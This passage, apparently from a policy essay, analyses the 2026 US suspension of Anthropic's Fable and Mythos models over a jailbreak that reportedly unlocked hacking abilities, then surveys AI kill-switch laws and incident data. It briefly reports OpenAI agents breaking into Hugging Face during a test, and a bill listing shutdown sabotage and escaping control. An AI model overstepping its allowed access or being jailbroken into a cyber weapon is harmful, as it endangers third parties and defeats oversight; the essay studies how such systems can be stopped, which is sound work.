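On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

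### What the two sides disagreed about

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both the company's side and the government's. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, he said, the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort.

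In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The two reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak matters more if a hostile intelligence service can use it. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did not explain which military uses the models made possible. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

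In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It objected that the method was narrow, that the weaknesses it exposed were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that nobody had shown any resulting harm. It added that hardly any company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to all of them. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything.

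Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some much weaker than Fable, and reported that every one could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

Outsiders mostly sided with the company or withheld judgment. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 cybersecurity leaders, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. The signers know the subject well, though some also wanted the models for their own work. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

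Both the government and Anthropic cite the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. A detailed report from CAISI would be better evidence than either side's summary.

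### Why a state may owe more than a passer-by

A rider at Davis station owed McCluskey help because she was there and could easily give it. A government owes its citizens more, because it taxes them, forbids them most ways of protecting themselves by force, and takes responsibility for protecting them in return. American law bars even a hacking victim from breaking into the hacker's computer, so the victim has a strong complaint if the government does nothing about the hacker.

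Courts disagree about how much of this duty is law. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son. They left the boy with him, and the father beat him until he suffered permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally doesn't require the state to protect people from private violence. But in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities can breach the right to life if they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to particular people's lives and didn't take reasonable steps to avert it. Neither ruling would have obliged a government to stop Fable, whose possible victims nobody could identify, so the duty in this case is moral and political.

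A government also has better means than a passer-by. It can test a model before release, gather intelligence on who is likely to misuse it, and order the company to act. Ignorance is therefore less often an excuse. A government also has the authority to decide for everyone, which matters because when many individuals can each stop a system, they will stop harmless ones too often. But a government's mistakes are also much larger. A traffic cone delayed one car by about ten minutes, whereas Lutnick's letter led to a worldwide shutdown.

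Many of the people who lost access were not the government's own citizens. A government may put its citizens' safety first, but it still has to justify what it does to foreigners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. The paper argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes doesn't make the United States better prepared for a crisis, because it weakens the shared evidence and trust that everyone would need.

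The government also wasn't a neutral third party. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. A bad motive wouldn't show that the order was unjustified, as with the driver who turns the trolley out of hatred, but it does give us less reason to trust the government's claim of danger.

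### How likely does the danger have to be?

A government that waits for proof may act too late, so it has to act on the probability *p* that the danger is real. Let *H* be the harm a real danger will do if nobody stops the system, and *e* the probability that stopping the system prevents that harm. Stopping the system causes a loss *C* whether or not the danger is real.

Without a stop, the expected harm is *pH*. With a stop, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*, because everyone bears the cost and the harm still happens if the stop fails. Stopping is therefore better on expected harm when

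*p* > *C* / (*eH*).

The table works this out for a harm of 200, measured in the same invented units as the cost.

| Cost of the stop (*C*) | Chance that it prevents a real harm (*e*) | Stop if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% |
| 50 | 100% | 25% |

Most of the dispute over Fable concerns these quantities. Sacks was claiming that *H* was large when he spoke of a cyber weapon, and Anthropic was claiming it was small when it replied that the jailbreak was narrow. The company's point about rival models concerns *e*, since an attacker who loses Fable can switch to another model. If stopping Fable would prevent a real harm only one time in a hundred, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, and no stop at that cost could be worthwhile. Nobody had shown any harm, but that is only weak evidence about *p* because the model had been public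 for three days.

Anthropic warned that the same standard would halt the whole industry. That is a fair point about *C*, which would be far higher for stopping every new model than for stopping one, but it doesn't show that Fable was safe. If every company's safeguards have the same flaw, that may be a reason to worry about all of them.

A low threshold also means many mistaken stops. If a government stops a hundred systems that each have a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 99 will be harmless. In the table's first row, those hundred stops would cost 200 and prevent an expected 200 of harm, for no net gain. Nearly all of that cost would fall on companies that had done nothing wrong.

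The formula is also easy to abuse. If *H* rises to two million, the threshold falls to one in a million, a probability nobody can distinguish from one in a hundred million. An official could justify stopping anything by imagining a large enough harm, so he needs some positive evidence that the danger is real before the size of *H* counts.

The table's first row might describe a two-week pause, and the last a permanent withdrawal. A 5 per cent chance that the danger is real would justify the pause but not the permanent withdrawal, provided that two weeks are enough to find and repair the problem. Whether a stop is justified can therefore depend on whether it can be reversed.

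### Small losses and one death

The calculation adds up everybody's losses, which many philosophers think is a mistake. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television station's transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks we must switch it off, however many viewers there are, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's and their complaints don't add up to one that is.

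Most of Fable's users lost about as much as the viewers did. They went eighteen days without one model while Anthropic's other models kept working. If such losses can never outweigh somebody's death, however many people bear them, *C* should exclude them, and the threshold for stopping a system that might kill someone falls nearly to zero.

One reply is that some of the losses weren't small. A legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued the government and claimed that each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). But the company was arguing its own case, and it had used the model for only three days. The defenders' loss is harder to dismiss. If a hospital's security team would have used Mythos to find a weakness in its systems, and an attacker finds it first, patients may die because of the stop, and their claims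 are as serious as anyone's.

Another reply is that refusing to add up small losses would forbid too much. Alastair Norcross has pointed out that lower speed limits would save lives and merely inconvenience drivers, yet few people think governments must keep lowering them. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve defend intermediate positions, on which smaller claims add up against a grave one only if each is serious enough in comparison. Many lost legs might outweigh a death, but no number of missed goals could. An interrupted coding session would then count for nothing against a life, while the loss of a livelihood might count for something. This seems the most plausible of the three positions, though its defenders have trouble saying exactly how serious a loss must be to count.

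Jones, though, is already in agony, while Fable had no known victim. Suppose the jailbreak had a 1 per cent chance of causing one death among 100 million people, all equally exposed. Each person's risk of dying would be one in ten billion, which most people would accept for a trivial convenience. Johann Frick argues that we should justify a risky policy to each person by her prospects before the outcome is known. If everyone exposed to the risk also benefits from the model, each might reasonably want it left on. The argument is much weaker for a patient who has never used Fable and whose hospital is an obvious target.

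Some philosophers say that merely being put at risk gives a person no claim. Stephen Perry has argued that exposure to a risk is not in itself a harm, since a person who isn't hurt has lost nothing. If only harm gave people a claim, Fable's users would have had one when they lost the model, but its possible victims would have had none until somebody attacked them.

But suppose a man plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger's head and the gun doesn't fire. Nearly everyone thinks he has wronged her, even though she never finds out. A claim that arose only with the injury would also come too late to help prevent it. A better view is that people already have a claim to reasonable precautions against being harmed, and that what is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. A one-in-ten-billion risk might require no precautions.

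A state's duty may not depend on any particular person's claim to protection. A health inspector can close a filthy restaurant before anyone has fallen ill, without knowing which diners she is protecting.

### What the government owed Anthropic

The restaurant's owner can also expect the inspector to tell him what is wrong, give him a chance to appeal, and list what he must fix before he can reopen.

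The government had a reason to keep the details of the jailbreak from the public, because publishing them would have helped attackers, but that did not justify keeping them from the company that had to fix it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* suggests that the government could at least have published the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. It could have done so without publishing instructions for hacking.

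Fewer agencies than usual also reviewed the evidence behind the order. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which is used to tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that these letters don't need their sign-off, and that no interagency review took place. Skipping that review is defensible on the first afternoon if officials really think that hours matter, but much less so in the second week.

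The order's legality is uncertain. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who types a question into Fable never sees the numbers or code that make up the model, and the Commerce Department had classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Harvard Law Review suggests that the department might point to *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. It finds this argument weak because the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States exempts compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original code from it.

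Legion's lawsuit might have settled the question, but the company dropped it once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. A short stop can easily end before a court rules on it. Requiring a review even after the stop has ended would ensure that such cases are still examined and help officials judge the next one better.

The order has made informal requests harder to refuse. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models that same month at the government's request, though under protest, according to Perez. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model if they don't voluntarily share it before release.

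### Turning it back on

Perez notes that Anthropic's models came back in steps that depended on evidence, and that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover how a model returns to service. Mythos came back before Fable despite having fewer safeguards. The risk depends on who is using a model as well as on what it can do, and the government had approved each organisation on the Mythos list. Fable was going back to the general public, so its safeguards mattered more.

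The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and sends them to a weaker model. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous, users are putting up with this for an unnecessary fix. If the government was right, the 99 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only the technique Amazon reported and is little evidence of how the classifier would handle the next one.

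Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models (techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that officials didn't explain which changes or assurances had persuaded them. A company should know in advance what it must show to get a model back online, and someone outside the company should check that it has met those requirements.

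The burden of proof ought to shift to the government as time passes. On the first day a government may act on thin evidence, because waiting could be disastrous and the stop has done little harm. With each further week the stop does more harm and the government has had longer to investigate. An order that expired after, say, two weeks unless officials renewed it with evidence would place that burden on them.

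Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easy it is to find. These are sensible criteria, and the first is close to *e* in the calculation above. But the companies would be helping to decide when a government should not act against their own products, so officials would need to be able to set the scores themselves.

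In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He could hardly have promised to keep them fixed, since someone may find a worse jailbreak. But a hospital or small company that relies on such a model can prepare for it to go offline again only if it knows which circumstances he meant.

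## Recorded incidents and the law: who stopped the system and who had to

Governments have seldom stopped an AI system the way the United States stopped Fable. Perez studied 1,213 recorded incidents in which an AI system was central to some harm, and found only 58 in which an order from an agency or an executive stopped the system. In 972 of the incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system.

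The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms that a non-profit compiles from published reports. Perez used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents and predates the Fable order and the attack on Hugging Face. He used 80 incidents to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them independently for the other 1,400. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. He finalised the questions before the coding began. He also registered his rules for settling disagreements between the models before applying them to the whole set, but by then he had previewed the disagreements in 200 incidents.

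Perez counts an action as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count this, because the harm was over. He does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The two cases seem similar, so the 80 per cent figure depends partly on fine judgments about when a harm is over.

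In about 80 per cent of incidents, the models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and Perez settled the rest. Where doubt remained, he assumed there had been a stop. The opposite assumption would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 per cent. He also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five. The bigger problem is that the database may have no record of systems that someone switched off before they hurt anybody, so we can't conclude that people fail to stop four out of five dangerous systems.

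### Who did the stopping

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

People and institutions made 209 of the 241 stops. The fewest stops came from a device inside the system that halted it in time, which is how people commonly imagine a kill switch.

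Courts, agencies, platforms and cloud providers together made 133 stops, or 55 per cent. Third parties must have made nearly all of these, though a platform sometimes cuts off a system it built itself. The 76 private decisions are harder to classify because Perez's figures don't separate developers that stopped their own systems from customers, such as shops, that switched off software they had bought. Microsoft, for example, stopped its own system in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist messages. Third parties therefore made between about 133 and 209 of the stops.

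None of the study's categories covers a passer-by who stops a machine by hand, as the firefighters did on Hayes Street, so the study doesn't measure how often bystanders step in.

### A metro, a welfare office and an aircraft

In March 2022 a judge in São Paulo ordered the city's metro company, a deployer in the sense used here, to halt a facial-recognition system. Public defenders and civil society groups had sued the company. The judge issued an interim order because the system might infringe passengers' fundamental rights, before the court had decided whether it did. She had the authority to stop the system, which millions of passengers did not, but a judge can use that authority only when someone brings a case.

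Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments in Australia, shows how long it can take to stop a harmful system. The scheme divided a person's yearly income evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported for each one. People with irregular earnings could look as if they had been overpaid, and the government demanded the money back. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that this calculation didn't prove a debt. Each ruling bound the government only in the case before him, and the government neither appealed nor changed its method.

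On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court set aside a debt that the scheme had raised against Deanna Amato. Perez counts this as a court stopping the system, but notes that the government, which had deployed it, had already stopped raising debts this way, apparently because it expected to lose. Carney had found the same fault two years earlier, but he could only cancel a debt, not halt the scheme.

Agencies can act without waiting for a lawsuit. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. It acted on preliminary evidence three days after the second crash. China's regulator had grounded the aircraft two days earlier, and many others had followed. But all these regulators had let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first crash.

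### What was missing in the other 972

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. He classified the other 632 as lacking either the legal authority for a stop (506) or the technology (126).

His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it at sentencing, with some cautions, and no other institution took responsibility for withdrawing it.

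The description "no authority" can mislead when the question is a moral one. Suppose a company could have switched off its own harmful system but no law required it to. One could say that a stop was available, because the company had the switch, or that it was missing, because nobody could make the company use it. The two models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Under either description, the victim has the same complaint, that the company could have switched the system off and didn't. A missing legal power excuses a regulator who had no other means of acting, but it doesn't excuse the company.

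The large share of legal gaps also depends on Perez's instruction to the models to count harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He gave this instruction because he thinks such cases mainly lack a duty to take the material down and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that reliably screening the material beforehand isn't technically feasible, and that another reader might call many of these cases technical. Both models cited the instruction in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all of those as technical would reduce the legal share from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent.

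The missing element was legal in only 20 per cent of cases where the harm was physical, and in 14 per cent of cases involving systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. In the second group, someone usually had the authority but lacked a working way to stop the system. People also stopped these systems more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for the least autonomous ones. Perez doesn't know whether that is because the systems were more dangerous or because people were warier of them.

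### When a deployer must suspend a system

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a system between the company that supplies it, called the provider, and the deployer. Under Article 14(4)(e), a provider must build a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must choose that person, who needs the competence, training and authority for the job, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

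Article 26(5) goes further and requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it *as instructed* may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the kinds of risk listed in SpringLex's *Article 79*. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay.

Suppose nurses notice that a hospital's triage software keeps ranking patients with one kind of chest pain too low. The hospital must suspend its use of the software once it has reason to think the software *may* be dangerous, even without proof that it is at fault. The duty of rescue similarly requires a bystander to act on the evidence she has. But the hospital suspends only its own use, and the software keeps running in every other hospital that bought it. Perez adds that the provider writes the instructions that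 a deployer such as the hospital follows to monitor the system, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding risks.

The wording also makes no exception for a suspension that would do more harm than it prevents. If the hospital has no other way to sort patients in a crowded waiting room, switching off a flawed tool could kill more people than leaving it on. A court might avoid that result by reading "risk" narrowly, since EU product law addresses dangers beyond what is acceptable for a product's purpose, but an explicit exception in the Act would be better.

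None of this binds deployers yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Article 26 now applies from either 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). The earlier date is for systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 14 is in the same chapter and was postponed to the same dates. A grace period also exempts many systems already on the market until somebody significantly changes their design.

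### Orders to stop

Under Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that companies prepare such a shutdown, so the government could order a company to use one that it was never required to install.

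In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users, and shut the system down. It covers systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company would have to comply if it operated such a system, or a product containing one, offered it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That could include a large deployer as well as a developer.

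The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include sabotaging a shutdown, escaping control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

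*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and the Fable order, but the bill doesn't fit either case very well. Its emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred, and with Fable the government was worried about one that hadn't. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by then, but the bill should cover its own leading example without relying on that argument.

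The table compares the bill with some of the laws in Perez's survey.

| Law | Who must stop | What triggers the duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to consider that proper use may present a risk | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Korea, Article 60(3) | Whoever the agency asks | A request to prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
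| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers | A serious incident | In force |
| China, rules on human-like AI services | The provider | Discovery of a major security threat | In force |
| California AI Transparency Act | A licensee | Loss of its licence for disabling the disclosure that content is AI-generated | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large operators | An order after a covered incident | Bill |

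Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements to stop an AI system in only seven: the five enacted laws in the table, an earlier Chinese measure and a second Korean act. That ratio slightly understates how much the law requires, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and twelve are international texts, technical standards or corporate commitments. Seven of the remaining fifteen contain a binding requirement. The survey also leaves out vehicle codes, so it omits California's rules on driverless cars.

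Only three of the seven provide a way to halt a system in operation: the EU's, Vietnam's and the Korean provision in the table. The other four suspend a service or withdraw somebody's right to use it. No instrument in force requires anything of the companies whose servers, chips or electricity keep an AI system running. Platforms and cloud providers made 34 of the recorded stops, none of which this body of law required.

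Hosts have duties about what AI systems produce. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a platform that receives a valid request from a person shown in a non-consensual intimate image must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Removal ends that harm to the victim, but the program that made the image may go on making others.

### What Perez would change

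Perez wants a public agency to have emergency power over infrastructure providers, including cloud companies and the services that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could order them to interrupt a particular activity to avert serious, imminent harm. It would give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users, and state what must happen before the system restarts. Each order would expire after a short time unless the agency justified it again. Before an agent went into service, everyone whose help might be needed to stop it would have to be bound by a common plan.

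Perez would also let deployers see the provider's test records, and would require the authorities to investigate credible evidence from a deployer and give a reasoned decision within a set time. Equipment controlled by an AI agent would need a marked manual control that anyone present could use. Because some attempts to stop a system will still fail, he would delay certain irreversible actions, for instance by holding a bank transfer for a period before it became final.

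One objection is that his incident data give little support for the part about software agents. Among highly autonomous systems, he found only 30 cases where the technology to stop them was missing. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and six involved software agents, the systems he is most concerned about. Emergency powers over cloud companies would not protect a child whom a mall robot fails to detect. Compliance would also cost money, and an intruder could seize any new switch or an official could misuse it. Perez would require every stop command to be authenticated, which reduces the risk of intrusion but not of official misuse.

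But a small number of past cases is weak evidence that a new technology is safe. The Hugging Face attack happened two months after his data end. The objection is strongest against the broad emergency power and weakest against the duty to have a working way to stop a system, because a company without one can't halt its own agents no matter who has the authority. Lawmakers could require companies to have this capacity now and keep the emergency power narrow until they know more.

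### Why everyone may wait

Giving more people the power to stop a system can also make each of them less likely to use it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Several people would benefit if a harm ended, and any one of them could end it, but only at some loss to themselves. Each would rather act than let the harm continue, but would prefer that someone else act.

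Let *U* be what each person gains when the harm ends, *K* the cost of acting, *n* the number of people, and *q* the chance that any one of them does nothing. A person who acts gets *U* − *K*. A person who waits gets *U* unless the other *n* − 1 all wait too, so on average she gets *U*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). If everyone behaves alike and nobody can do better by changing, the two must be equal, which means that *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *K*/*U*. The chance that nobody acts is then

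*q*ⁿ = (*K*/*U*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The table assumes that acting costs a tenth of what each person gains.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

When ten people could each stop a dangerous robotaxi by putting a cone on it, and each had a fixed chance of acting, at least one of them was almost certain to do so. Here, each person's chance of acting depends on what they expect the others to do, and each person added to the group leaves the victim slightly worse off.

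When Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in a laboratory, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann's theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, however, groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased. The model also assumes that everyone gains from ending the harm, but a cloud company may gain nothing from protecting strangers and lose a customer by doing it. If it would lose more than it gained by acting, it will do nothing even when it is the only one that can act.

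If a fine for inaction doubled what each of the ten stood to lose when nobody acted, the chance that nobody would act would fall from about 8 per cent to under 4. Naming one person who has to act works better, because she can't expect anyone else to do it. For the same reason, first-aid instructors teach people to point at one onlooker and say "you, call an ambulance".

Article 26(5) singles out the deployer, at least for its own use of a system. Korea's law, however, lets any agency head make the request to the developer, the provider or the user, so every agency can assume that another is handling the matter.

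### Dividing a duty

Diekmann's formula predicts what people will do if each considers what she herself stands to gain or lose, but it doesn't establish what their duties are. A 23 per cent probability that a rider at Davis would press the button, for example, doesn't measure how far she met her duty.

One person was enough to end the harm in that case, so each rider had a full duty to rescue McCluskey until someone did. A rider who thought someone else was already dealing with it could have asked.

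This account doesn't work when no single person can do enough to stop the system. An agent may run its program on one company's servers and its model on another's, and act through tools that belong to several more. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers had to contain it together. Perez quotes one participant as saying that the group could not compel its members, because anyone it pushed too hard would have left.

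In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people, such as strangers in a train carriage, can be responsible for failing to act together. She thought they could be if the right action was obvious to any reasonable person. If it wasn't, they could still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide what to do. Stephanie Collins has argued that only a group with a way of making decisions can have duties of its own. She thinks each stranger in the carriage has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. On either view, a cloud company that sees signs of an attack ought to contact those who control the other parts of the system, even though it controls only one part itself.

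Onora O'Neill worries that if nobody has settled who must help, a person in need can't say who has failed her. O'Neill thinks a right to help is hollow until institutions assign the duty. David Miller suggests assigning it by connection to the victim's plight, such as having caused it, having benefited from it, or being best able to put it right. By these tests, the deployer of a harmful system usually comes before its cloud company, and the cloud company before a stranger. In an emergency, though, ability ought to come first, so the person next to the switch should press it and leave the question of whose job it was until afterwards.

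In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) place the duty at an earlier stage. They describe a "control gap", in which a machine does a job for which a person would need the capacity to respond to moral reasons, but the machine lacks that capacity. Such gaps expose others to unacceptable risk, so people have a duty to close them, for example through safety engineering or human control. This account would put designers, manufacturers and regulators under scrutiny well before a bystander had to try to stop the system. However, each of these parties may wait for another to act first.

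### When the others do nothing

Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are standing on the bank. Each adult could save one child, but one adult walks away. Must the other adult go back for the second child after saving the first?

Liam Murphy has argued that morality shouldn't require a person to sacrifice more than she would have to if everyone did their part. This principle is attractive for a problem like world poverty, where people who give could otherwise have to make up for everyone who doesn't. But in the pond case, it seems to allow a rescuer who has already done her share to leave while a child drowns in front of her.

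Anja Karnein replies that the unfairness is between the two adults. The rescuer has a complaint against the man who left, but the child did nothing to deserve losing help because of it. This seems right, as long as the second rescue is still reasonable in itself. Similarly, courts often hold several people jointly and severally liable for an injury, so the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them, who may then pursue the others for their shares.

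If one party fails to stop a harmful AI system, the next may have only a cruder way to do it. A deployer can suspend one faulty agent. If the deployer refuses, its cloud company may be able to act only by closing the whole account, which could also hold a clinic's appointment system. If the cloud company refuses too, the electricity supplier could cut the power to the building, which would also cut off every other customer there. Having to do somebody else's job is a weak reason for either company to leave a dangerous system running, and the disruption to the clinic's patients is a much stronger one.
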